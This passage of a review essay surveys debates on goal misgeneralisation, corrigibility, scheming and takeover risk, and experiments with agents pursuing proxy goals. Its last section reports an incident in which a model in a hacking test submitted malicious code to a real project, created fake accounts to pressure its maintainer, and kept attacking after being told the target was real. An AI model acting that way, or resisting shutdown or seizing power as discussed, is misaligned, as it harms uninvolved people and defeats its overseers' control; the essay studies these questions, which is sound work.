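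The weak version shows that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how far the behaviour will depart from what the designers wanted. The outcome in the squiggle example is terrible because the example assumes a drive unconnected to human welfare. Sotala's disease example is reassuring because people already approved of altruism before they found new ways to act on it.

### The argument from human numbers

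Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that evolution succeeded outright, measuring success by the number of copies of human genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts humans above 10,000, a score they reached very quickly by evolutionary standards. He would expect to find ruins of extinct intelligent species if intelligence usually led species to abandon reproduction, but he knows of none. He recognises that only a surviving species could ask whether this happens, but he thinks survivors could still have found the remains of others.

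His critics answered that natural selection promotes genes that become more common *relative to* other genes in the population, not large populations. The commenter TekhneMakre illustrated this with two imaginary genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy of A makes every member reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects. When a species has filled its habitat, A spreads to every member even if it drives the species to extinction, while B disappears even though it would have helped everyone. Someone who sees an extreme result and only then calls it the target will never find a misaligned outcome.

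By the relative measure, people plainly fail to do all they could for their genes, and they often know it. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares tests this by asking whether readers would like to be killed and replaced by an entity that used their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared about genetic fitness above everything else would consider this one of the best offers they could receive, but Soares would refuse it.

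Cannell considers the choice of measure irrelevant. In the outcome that people fear from AI, humanity dies out and scores zero, whereas humans are not close to zero on any reasonable measure of evolutionary success. He counts the gene copies that exist, while his opponents compare that number with how many there could have been. A question to Cannell in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution* shows why this difference matters: would it be a success if a single superintelligent AI cared about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about maximising the number of their descendants? In *A lot of people want kids*, part of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that cares a tiny amount. It might keep a few humans on a small preserve and spend almost all the universe's resources on something pointless. They expect something far worse, but they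 would consider even this a very bad plan.

Cannell's evidence is also about the past. *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date*, a comment on his essay, asks how likely it is that human drives work only in environments similar enough to the ancestral one. Another commenter expected selection to correct the recent fall in births, because groups that have few children will shrink while others grow. Someone replied that this takes at least "a few handfuls of generations", and that people may change their circumstances faster than that. If they do, selection will always be responding to conditions that no longer exist, and today's population size will be a poor guide to what happens next.

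### An argument that condemns all descendants

Robin Hanson objects in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning also leads to a conclusion about human descendants that few people would accept. If you can learn little about what a mind will want later from the process that shaped it, this applies to our descendants as well as to AI, because selection and culture will change them too. Hanson divides all future creatures into a small "us" and a much bigger "them". Nobody can predict what "they" will want and "they" will be more powerful, so by the same reasoning they will kill "us", and we should prevent them from ever existing.

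Some people have told Hanson that AI differs from other descendants because it might change faster. He replies that human values can also change quickly through culture, and he isn't sure why clock time should matter more than the rate at which the creatures experience events. Others say that human desires are less pliable than those of AI systems. Hanson thinks the difference is much smaller, because culture makes people quite pliable.

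Clock time matters to anyone who has to correct a system. Parents and institutions have decades to notice that a new generation is turning out differently and to respond. If an AI's behaviour changes in an afternoon and retraining takes a month, its operators get no extra time to respond just because the AI experiences the afternoon as longer. Human descendants also inherit nearly the same senses and reward circuitry as their parents, which limits how far culture can change them. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares regard culture as minor compared with DNA, which would explain why they worry less about human descendants.

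His objection is stronger against the claim that all influence has to come early. He suggests that people might have a long time to react to an AI's varying behaviour and reward what they like. A comment below the essay quotes Maarten Boudry, who offers dogs as a model. Most dogs are friendly because breeders do not breed from dogs that attack people. Boudry calls an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and he thinks AI is still domesticated in this sense because people decide which systems to develop and release. This control can correct a bad drive in the next version, provided the present version doesn't do irreversible harm first.

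Hanson also doubts that prior selection or training makes prediction impossible. In another comment, Falk Lieder argues that sucralose and sex with contraception were the kind of thing one could have predicted. Any agent with limited abilities needs detectors for useful intermediate goals, such as getting food, and each detector can check only a few features. Something new was therefore likely to match those features one day without achieving the goal. Erich Grunewald replies that this argument works for simple cases but does not explain the peacock's tail, poetry, chess or monasticism. He allows that Lieder's model might show that failures are very likely, even if it can't predict many of their forms.

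### Byrnes's designer

Steven Byrnes, who writes about how the brain learns and what that implies for AI, takes a position between the two camps in his January 2025 review of the "sharp left turn" debate. He agrees with Pope that learning within a lifetime resembles AI training more closely than evolution does, but he thinks that comparison is worrying too.

To show why, he replaces natural selection with an intelligent designer called Ev, working on the African savannah 100,000 years ago. Ev wants to make humans who will spread their genes. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives that serve as its reward function, so that injuries hurt and sugar tastes good, especially to someone hungry. She tests her humans on the savannah, adjusts the design until they do well, and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years.

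Ev corresponds to the AI programmers, lifetime learning to AI training, and adult humans to the trained systems. Byrnes expects these systems will eventually act and invent things without detailed human approval.

Much of what her humans go on to do would surprise Ev. They care about walking under ladders and about the position of Jupiter. She gave them a drive to explore their surroundings, and some satisfy it indoors by exploring video game landscapes. Others dislike the drives she designed and alter them, taking Ozempic to reduce their hunger or Adderall to change how their attention works. She could hardly have foreseen the details, though it is easy to say in hindsight that she should have foreseen some of it.

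Pope's arithmetic does not refute this story, because Ev chose the learning algorithm and the rewards deliberately and the story does not depend on a billion-fold gap between two learning processes. It also does not depend on the strong version of the evolution argument. The humans' drives can stay as she made them while the humans change the world in which those drives operate.

The story does depend on Ev's long absence. If she had come back every few years, she could have noticed the first sweet shops and adjusted the sense of taste. Developers can return to their systems much more often, but Byrnes expects AI to need less human involvement as it learns. Mowshowitz says he had already pointed out in 2023 that language models could not learn autonomously the way humans and the game-playing program AlphaZero can, and that people should expect future models to do so. A system that keeps learning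 this way could move further from its tested behaviour between inspections.

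## The view that strange motives can still produce safe behaviour

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) accepts much of what Yudkowsky and Soares say about acquired drives but denies that disaster follows. As he reconstructs their argument, AI ends up with a tangle of strange drives, and a superintelligence with such drives takes over and creates a world people would find worthless. Carlsmith wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, which develops Claude, and speaks only for himself.

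Carlsmith somewhat doubts that the drives will be so strange. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before developers train them to be good assistants, so they have concepts such as honesty early enough for those concepts to shape what they pursue. Ancestral humans, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness. Carlsmith also objects that pessimists treat failures as evidence, such as the erratic behaviour of Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, without considering how rare they are. Soares discounts good behaviour in familiar conditions, but Carlsmith counts the mostly good behaviour of released models as evidence because they constantly meet requests unlike those in their training.

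Still, Carlsmith finds it plausible that the drives are alien. In a December 2025 talk, he read out a model's private reasoning about whether to cheat on a task. The phrase "they parted illusions" kept recurring in that reasoning for no obvious reason. So he asks what would follow if Yudkowsky and Soares were right about the drives.

### Motives about outcomes and motives about actions

Carlsmith thinks their argument updates an older one, which held that an AI's values must be exactly right. A flawed measure of how good a world is can agree closely with the correct measure across all the ordinary worlds anyone has compared. But a powerful optimiser searches a far larger range, and the world that scores highest on the flawed measure may be no better than a random one by the correct measure. Carlsmith accepts this for motives aimed at long-term outcomes. He even thinks a system with perfect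 long-term values would take over, because power helps with almost any long-term aim, and that people would then no longer control the future, even if that future might be good.

A motive can instead apply to the action itself. Someone with a rule against lying refuses to tell a lie even if refusing will predictably lead them to tell five lies later. Someone who wanted to minimise their total number of lies would tell the one lie now. Carlsmith wants AI systems to treat instructions as the first person treats the rule against lying. The system should check whether an action follows its instructions and reject it if not, even when obeying now means that its operators will switch it off and it will never obey again. He most wants it to reject "rogue" behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Researchers call a system that accepts correction *corrigible*.

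People will also want systems that pursue results over several years, for example by running a business at a profit. Carlsmith suggests that such a system could pursue profit simply because that is what it was instructed to do, without caring about money for its own sake. The same instruction can also require it to obey the law.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with many drives is likely to have at least one that can never be fully satisfied, so it would always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that this gives the system a reason to take over, but other motives may outweigh it. The system may dislike the methods it would have to use, fear the consequences of failing, or already be fairly content with what it can get legitimately. A slight ambition would be enough to make it take over only if doing so had almost no downside. That might be the case for a system far more powerful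 than everyone else, but Carlsmith is mainly concerned with earlier systems, whose options people can still restrict and whose work could help make later ones safe.

### Honesty and "schmonesty"

Carlsmith illustrates how odd reasons can lead to the right refusal by imagining two systems that behave identically in training. One cares about honesty and the other about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in every training case but differs from it in some others. He doesn't define the concept, but a schmonest system might, for example, refuse to make any statement that contradicts a written record.

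Suppose each system manages a company's computers and could gain permanent control of them by telling its supervisor that a security check succeeded, when the log shows that it failed. Both systems refuse to give the false report, so neither gains control. The honest system refuses because the report would deceive the supervisor. The schmonest system refuses because the report would contradict the log, and it may not care about the supervisor at all.

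Schmonesty is a proxy, like the red ground that the lunar lander steered for. If the company stopped keeping logs, schmonesty would no longer keep the system from lying. But Carlsmith's standard for safety requires only that the system behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets, or fail in a way that isn't catastrophic, so schmonesty need not match honesty perfectly. A schmonest system that gave its supervisor a nonsensical answer when it found no log would be a nuisance, but it would not have seized control of anything.

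People's concepts of honesty also differ. Two friends may disagree about some far-fetched cases and still agree about nearly every case in ordinary life. If you trust one of them in an unusual situation, this small difference is a reason to be less sure of the other, but it doesn't make the other dishonest.

### Image classifiers and search

Carlsmith's main evidence that this tolerance is realistic comes from image classifiers, networks that label pictures. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus while people still see a gorilla, so the network must be using different features from the ones people use. Classifiers still label many unfamiliar pictures correctly, and people rely on them.

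Carlsmith compares choosing a picture that contains a cat with choosing an action that fits a common-sense reading of instructions. He thinks that if accurate training examples are enough for a system to perform well on unfamiliar cats, they may also be enough for unfamiliar actions, provided the system is not deliberately misleading its developers. He says he is no expert on the classifier evidence, and that systems which might destroy the world must meet a far higher standard. An error rate of one in ten thousand, which is tolerable when labelling photos, would be unacceptable for attempted takeovers.

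The comparison works best when the system only has to recognise something. Recognising an unfamiliar cat probably requires a less robust concept of a cat than producing the most catlike image possible, because the second task pushes the concept to its extreme. Carlsmith hopes that prohibitions will work like recognition, filtering out forbidden actions before the system chooses among the rest on other grounds.

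A questioner at Carlsmith's talk pointed out that a classifier doesn't search, whereas future systems may search hard through possible actions. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason to worry about generalisation. The altered gorilla shows why, since pictures like it are easy to find only by looking for them. A system that searches thousands of plans for the most profitable one that passes its filter is, in effect, looking for the filter's mistakes, and it can find them even if the filter itself maximises nothing.

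In a footnote to the essay, Carlsmith concedes that small errors are dangerous when a prohibition has to restrain a separate drive towards some outcome. He is more hopeful about a system that pursues the outcome only because its instructions require it. If that system's grasp of "following instructions" fails in strange conditions, its pursuit of the outcome may fail too, which would make it less useful but not necessarily dangerous. The tolerable amount of error therefore depends on which of these systems training produces, and the classifier evidence cannot show which one it is.

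Carlsmith's opponents have argued that slightly wrong values, optimised hard, produce a worthless world. He says they also need to show, and have not shown, that a slightly wrong set of rules for rejecting actions, which produced identical behaviour in training, would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power. The request is fair, because they claim near-certainty. But the lack of such an argument doesn't rule out the danger, and Carlsmith himself calls reliance on alien drives "extremely scary".

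### What rapid change does to the difficulties he concedes

Prohibitions may leave a harmful route open. To get the outcome it wants, a system that will not lie may find a way to take over without lying. This is called the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem, and Carlsmith notes that it would affect even a system with perfectly human moral rules, if the system had enough routes to power. A system will break a weak rule if it gains enough by doing so, but one with an absolute rule against lying may become so obsessed with avoiding any chance of a false statement that it stops being useful.

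Rapid change makes this worse because new technology makes possible actions that nobody thought to prohibit, and the policy keeps its old prohibitions until the next update. Change can also increase what the system would gain by breaking a rule, so that a rule that outweighed the gain last year no longer does. Even the rule's meaning may shift. Carlsmith gives the example of a system whose concept of lying depends on something like Newtonian physics, but which then starts to think in terms of something like quantum mechanics. A broad instruction to accept correction should withstand such changes better than a list of forbidden acts, but only if the system still interprets it as people do.

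Alien motives are also harder to extrapolate. People can guess how a friend will behave in a new situation partly by imagining themselves there, but for a schmonest system they have only its record. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, August 2025) describes how a record can still support predictions. Suppose developers have trained a system never to press a button that would give it more computing power, but have never tested it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can leave fans of several other teams out of training, then check whether the system still avoids pressing the button when it first meets them. If it does, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans.

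This works because one group of fans is much like another, but when the world changes quickly, the next situation may resemble nothing the developers could have set aside. Carlsmith points out that nobody can now collect data on how a system would behave if someone had really cured cancer, or if its own intelligence had greatly increased. Training also includes few tasks that take months. In a fast-changing world, examples might be out of date by the time developers had gathered enough of them.

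Carlsmith considers the most fundamental difficulty to be that good behaviour must carry over on the first occasion that matters. Developers can't safely give a system a real chance to take over to see whether it refuses, because if it accepts, they may not get to try again. A system might also *scheme*, behaving well during tests so that people will give it such a chance. In his December 2025 talk, Carlsmith said that nobody had yet seen a model reason that it was alien to humans and should therefore take over. He counted this as evidence against the pessimists' picture but said that this might change within six months.

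For the first occasion, he proposes separating changes in a system's abilities from changes in its options. Giving a kind and honest person the chance to rob you is less risky if you have not first given them a drug that transforms their intelligence. Likewise, developers should raise a system's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, and test it thoroughly at that level before giving it more freedom. Each generation of systems could help make the next one safe, so no single step would have to be very large.

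This work takes time. Another questioner at the talk described a hypothetical company whose AI has just invented a new kind of AI that works quite differently. China has stolen the old system, and the company has two months to put a million copies of the new one in charge of its research. Carlsmith agreed that a fundamentally new design would be a great reason to worry that earlier safety methods would stop working. Even with familiar methods, he said, scheming might begin after a jump in ability, and developers could then no longer trust the test results his approach depends on. His case is therefore much stronger for gradual progress than for a sudden burst.

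### Replies from the other side

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares appears to have published a direct reply, although Carlsmith thanks Soares for discussing the subject with him at length. The closest thing to a reply is a passage that Carlsmith quotes and answers from *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, part of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that a superintelligence would constantly meet extreme cases, because its intelligence would give it options that no human or AI has ever had. They compare this with modern diets, in which almost every food is extreme by ancestral standards. If they are right, the good record of image classifiers offers little reassurance about a superintelligence, since it comes mostly from pictures that are only moderately unfamiliar.

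Carlsmith considers this plausible but avoidable. Developers might keep training a system on the work it does, checking a random sample of its tasks. A dangerous opportunity could then arise in an unchecked task that looks like the checked ones, so the system would still be close to its training. This approach works only if the checks and updates keep pace with the system's work, and if people or trusted AI systems can judge that work accurately.

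Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that it is easy to make a system corrigible. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, another page of the supplement, argues that a smart AI would not by default let its developers change its goals. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* gives the usual reason: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This applies directly to motives about outcomes. Carlsmith relies on motives about actions because they need not create the same incentive, but a system with both kinds of motive still has that incentive. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked why AI systems wouldn't absorb ethical prohibitions as most children do. Yudkowsky answered that several things would go wrong at once, and that even if as many as three of them went exactly as they do in children, this would not be enough to save us.

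A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that corrigibility originally meant a system with no conflict between its planning and its restraints. The commenter expected current training only to surround a planner that still aims at results with prohibitions. Max Harms of MIRI takes a stricter view in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He thinks the only safe design is a system that defers entirely to its operators and has no other values, because any other preference will become distorted as the system repeatedly improves itself.

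Harms's design resembles the case in which Carlsmith is most hopeful, where everything else the system pursues comes from its motive to follow instructions. Harms and Carlsmith differ over how much change that motive has to survive. Carlsmith argues that a safe system would refuse to escape in order to improve itself without limit. The system has to refuse while it is still much weaker, so its motives need not stay safe through a transformation it never begins.

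## Whether the agent in a changed environment is pursuing a goal

Carlsmith and his opponents all describe an AI system as having motives, though they disagree about what those motives would lead it to do. Matthew Barnett's example of a red-seeking lander casts doubt on that description, because the lander flies skilfully into a crater although nothing inside it represents a goal. Barnett offered the example in 2020 against an explanation that Evan Hubinger and colleagues had published the year before. In their account, called *mesa-optimisation*, training produces a network that searches through possible plans and ranks them by its own objective. If that objective differs from the designers', the fault has a definite location inside the network, but Barnett thought the same failure could occur without one.

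### Rules and search

Barnett described a kind of program that observes the world, classifies what it observes as one of several states, runs the sequence of actions listed for that state and starts again. It never compares two actions or predicts what either would achieve. Someone could still invent a score that the program's behaviour happens to maximise, but Barnett thought this would usually be confusing.

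Barnett argued that such a program could still be competent enough to do much harm, because the listed actions need not be simple. One entry might call a subroutine that proves a theorem, and another might call one that computes the fastest route to Paris. These subroutines can do any amount of search, but a list of cases still determines which of them runs. If that list classifies red ground as a landing pad, improving the route-finding subroutine will just make the lander reach the crater sooner.

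Hubinger replied that this was optimisation, with a switch statement (code that picks from a list of cases) setting the objective. He saw nothing unnatural in an objective made of separate pieces. He also thought, though he was far from certain, that a system needs optimisation to become capable enough in enough situations to pose a serious risk.

Barnett then asked about a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Saying that this person maximises the chance of being a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails only restates the instructions. You could equally say that a calculator maximises the probability of displaying whatever its program makes it display.

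This is a good objection to calling the lander an optimiser, because its three thruster settings share nothing that a new target could redirect. But Barnett and Hubinger were partly describing different machines, and the objection is weaker against the more elaborate program. If dozens of entries each pass a destination to the same route-finder, changing the destination changes the whole journey, so it is informative to call the current destination the objective.

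The disagreement matters most to someone inspecting a system before its release. An inspector who expects an inner search will look for the part that proposes plans, the part that scores them, and what earns a high score, in order to compare the system's objective with the intended one. The lander has no such parts but still flies into craters, so an inspector who treated their absence as evidence of safety would approve it by mistake. The inspector needs to find out which feature of the scene triggers each entry in the lander's list, and whether the designers would have chosen that feature.

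Hubinger was not very worried about this, because he expected a fixed list of cases to be easier to read than the planner it controls. He worried more about a system whose objective and planning keep changing each other, perhaps through many layers, as seems to happen in people. Barnett expected realistic lists to be long and nested, and so harder to read than Hubinger supposed. One commenter gave the example of an ant colony, which searches effectively through behaviour spread over many ants, whether or not any single ant is searching. The same behaviour sometimes sends the ants into a "death spiral", in which they follow one another in a circle. Someone who understood their ordinary behaviour would not easily have predicted the spiral.

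### The coin and the permeable wall

All these systems were imaginary. Langosco and colleagues produced some of the first trained networks that failed in this way, though they point out that their experiments neither demonstrate nor address mesa-optimisation. They used Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a few. Their agents usually trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. Each network saw only the current picture and had no memory of earlier ones.

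In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of points; reaching it earns 10 and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. The researchers then fixed the agent's weights and put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

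They also trained agents with some of the coins moved. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer, and moving more coins helped further. An agent that ignores coins will still run into some by accident, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even the agent that had never seen a moved coin hit coins more often than that, so it may not have ignored them completely. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that did have memory, the agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible. In their version, training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough to produce an agent that collected coins everywhere.

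"Go right" and "go to the wall" describe what the original agent had learned in the ordinary levels equally well. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and kept going right, through the wall, in every one.

A second output of the same network was inconsistent with this behaviour. The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses the actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from the present situation. The critic's estimates help determine which actions the training algorithm reinforces. On 950 images from different stages of the game, the critic gave much higher values near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In levels with the permeable wall, the critic's value was highest just before the agent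 reached the wall. The actor had learned what the paper calls a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

The critic looks very like a stored objective, because its values rank situations and training used them to shape the policy. But an inspector who relied on those values would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, and would have been wrong all 114 times. This does not refute Hubinger, because the critic is used only during training and the finished agent doesn't use it to choose its actions. A planner that used its own scores to choose each move could be easier to predict from them. The experiment does show that an inspector who finds a ranking inside a network also has to check whether it controls the behaviour.

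### Cheese, lines and keys

In the first maze experiment, a mouse earned reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained with the cheese placed at random in a region near the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. As it grew, the mouse did better on mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, but to the researchers' mild surprise it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, a few exceptions had made a large difference. In the maze, the corner remained useful enough to follow even though it no longer gave the cheese's exact position.

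In the second maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. At the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem, which matched the line's colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched its shape. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Its training had not favoured either choice. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines. If the designers had wanted it to collect yellow things, the same behaviour would have been a success, so the failure depends on an intention that the training data did not express. Whether an agent's choices between such cues are coherent enough to predict is a separate question.

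The keys-and-chests game, which Barnett also suggested, differs because the proxy never matched the reward perfectly. The agent uses a key to open each chest, and only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test the ratio was reversed, and the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay lowered the discounted value of its reward.

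The game displays the keys the agent already holds in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those pictures while a chest stood unopened. A rule such as "move towards anything that looks like a key" explains both this behaviour and the hoarding. "It wants as many keys as possible" does not explain the attempts to collect the pictures well, since the agent already had those keys. Langosco and colleagues summarise the behaviour as a simple objective of collecting keys while sometimes visiting chests. This is a fair description of most episodes, but the odd ones fit Barnett's list of cases better.

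### A test for goal-directed behaviour

Langosco and colleagues also tested their formal definition, which compares an agent pursuing some reward with a fixed "device" as explanations of a recorded path. They used a 20-by-20 grid and paths generated by a script rather than by trained networks. Three of the four kinds of path went straight to some square. The fourth imitated a policy that had memorised a single route. It started in an unfamiliar place and moved at random for 50 steps, unless it crossed the old route, which it then followed to the end.

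For the agent explanation, any reachable square could be the goal, each was equally likely beforehand, and the agent could sometimes move at random. The devices were rules that chose a move based only on whether the square ahead was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. In the table below, the two middle columns give the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

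| Scripted path | Agent explanation | Device explanation | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, path reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, path wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Start and goal moved, path reaches the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test gave the results the researchers wanted. The path to the wrong place counted as just as goal-directed as the successful ones, and the wandering path did not count as goal-directed. But the researchers had written the paths to have these properties, so the result mainly confirms that the calculation works on clear cases. They acknowledge that sensible prior weights for possible objectives are hard to choose, and that the computation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

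The devices also had information only about the next square, so they could not follow an instruction such as "if the corner is above you, go up". The lander's rules depend on where the red ground lies, so they need more information than any device in this test had. The test was therefore almost certain to attribute a direct path to the wrong square to an agent, because the devices were the only rival explanations and could not have produced such a path reliably. An inspector can use the test to distinguish skilful travel to the wrong place from aimless movement, but not to determine whether the traveller is planning.

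Shah and colleagues apply their behavioural definition even to image classifiers, which take no actions. One skin-lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Another group trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using only wolf pictures with snow in them, and it learned to answer "wolf" whenever a picture contained snow. Shah and colleagues say these systems can be interpreted as having the goals of detecting rulers and snow. This interpretation describes the failure, but it gives no reason to expect that the system would overcome a new obstacle to keep detecting snow.

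### Shields, partners and needless questions

Shah and colleagues built Monster Gridworld, a 14-by-14 board that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains one point for each apple it collects and none for shields. It loses one point when a monster catches it, unless it holds a shield, in which case both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples afterwards.

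Some agents trained in episodes of 25 steps, and others in episodes of 100 or 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the first group had little experience of a board without them. The researchers then ran all the agents for 200 steps. The agents often destroyed every monster. After that, those trained in 25-step episodes kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than those trained in 200-step episodes. Agents trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained in 200-step episodes, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

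The agent itself caused the distribution shift by succeeding at the first part of its task, much as humans did when they invented contraception. The failure was also partial. The agents trained on short episodes still ate many apples, and Shah and colleagues place their behaviour in the middle of a range between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields only while there are monsters". A goal that comes in degrees is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network contains a single objective.

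Shah and colleagues found, rather than designed, the failure in which an agent followed an "anti-expert" through the coloured spheres in the wrong order. Another team had built the agent to learn from others. Whenever the agent had a partner during training, that partner knew the right order. The partner dropped out at random so that the agent had to remember what it had seen. The agent earned reward only for its own visits to the spheres, not for following. A separate part of the training taught it to predict its partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn. In the test, Shah and colleagues kept the partner present throughout and ran the agent 100 times with each kind of partner.

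Another example used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. The researchers showed it ten sample conversations in which a computer evaluates expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6, first asking the user for the value of each unknown. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. The model could also handle one or three unknowns. But when it had to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was and gave the correct answer, 8, only after the user replied. It did this even though the prompt stated that the computer gives the value once it knows all the variables. Shah and colleagues describe the goal it acquired as asking at least one question before answering. No weights had changed, so the misleading "training" consisted entirely of text in the prompt.

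### Agents with no chance to learn

A sceptic could say that the agent's failure is one of capability and has nothing to do with goals. The experimenters trained a network, froze it, changed its world and then faulted it for not knowing about the change. On this view, an agent that never had the chance to learn that coins move lacks a skill rather than having the wrong goal.

This objection is strongest for CoinRun. The original agent had fixed weights, no memory and no view of its reward, and running past a coin brought no immediate penalty, so it could not discover its mistake. It could already reach the places where the coins were, but it had no tendency to head for them. On Shah and colleagues' definition, this is a failure of capability only if a little tuning would not have supplied that tendency. The runs with 2% of coins moved suggest that very little extra experience is needed, although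 those agents trained on the mixed levels from the start rather than being briefly retrained afterwards. The cheese maze is a similar case, except that the agent there needed much more varied experience before it stopped relying on the corner.

The agent could reach either the gem or the line, and no amount of skill would have told it which one the designers had in mind, so its choice between them is hardly a failure of skill. The sceptic is partly right about keys and chests, because an agent that tries to pick up a picture of its own keys is confused about the game. But hoarding keys didn't require that confusion, and the agent had trained in an environment where only chests gave a reward.

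The objection is weaker for the shield collector. The agent could collect apples and did so during the test. Its training had also included the relevant evidence, since apples sometimes earned it a point and shields never did. It only lacked enough practice in the situation where that difference mattered.

The misled follower looks like a decisive counterexample, because it could observe every penalty and its training had required it to remember things within an episode. Shah and colleagues say it would be "straightforward in principle" for such an agent to realise its mistake. A sceptic can still reply that the agent had never met an unreliable partner, so it had never learned to stop following one when penalised. If so, the agent lacked the skill of in-context adaptation, and only trying to tune it briefly could show how close it was to having that skill.

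Gopher's needless question is harder to explain as incompetence, because the model could do the sum and its instructions specified when to answer. The tree-chopping agent's policy was never frozen, yet the agent cut down nearly all the trees before it learned to limit its chopping.

The objection is therefore plausible in some of these cases but does not fully succeed in any of them. "Goal" often does mean no more here than a stable pattern of competent behaviour. But the agent that follows the anti-expert keeps incurring penalties until somebody retrains it, whether an operator calls the missing disposition a skill or a goal.

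### When a model says its target is simulated

Unlike the game-playing agents, a language model can describe what it takes its situation to be, and can have that situation explained to it in words. An experimenter can therefore tell the model that its environment is not what it appears to be, and see whether its behaviour changes.

An incident in July 2026 prompted an experiment of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately on and the usual safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions affected real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the worst case,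 according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

While it worked, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they belonged to the exercise. This suggests that it may have sincerely mistaken the maintainer for a fictional character. If so, its willingness to attack is weak evidence of what it would do to a real person. In its first account, in August, UK AISI described the evidence as mixed and could not say how far the model had believed the maintainer was fictional.

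If a false belief caused the attack, correcting that belief should stop it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report on the incident, by replaying the episode in a simulation without internet access. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated or implied that the maintainer was a real human with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers ran the continuation 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

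After about four clarifications, the model began to say, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Even with all 16 clarifications in place, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. They then added a section that told the model outright not to attack, and it continued in three of 25 runs.

The last result narrows the possible explanations. An explicit prohibition stopped the model in 22 runs, so it could read its summary and act on it. Information about who would be hurt had no such effect. This is roughly what one would expect of a policy that pursues its assigned task by any route it has not been explicitly told to avoid, not of one that avoids harming real people but was misinformed.

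The mistaken-belief account could still hold if the model did not rely on what it was told, since a hacking exercise might well include a false notice that everything is real. The replay was a simulation, so a model that suspected this would have been correct. But the model usually acknowledged the harm when asked about the same summary, so it is hard to claim that it had simply dismissed the clarifications. The gap also depends somewhat on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where they said that attacking would hurt a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, Järviniemi and colleagues found a clear gap in three models: Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

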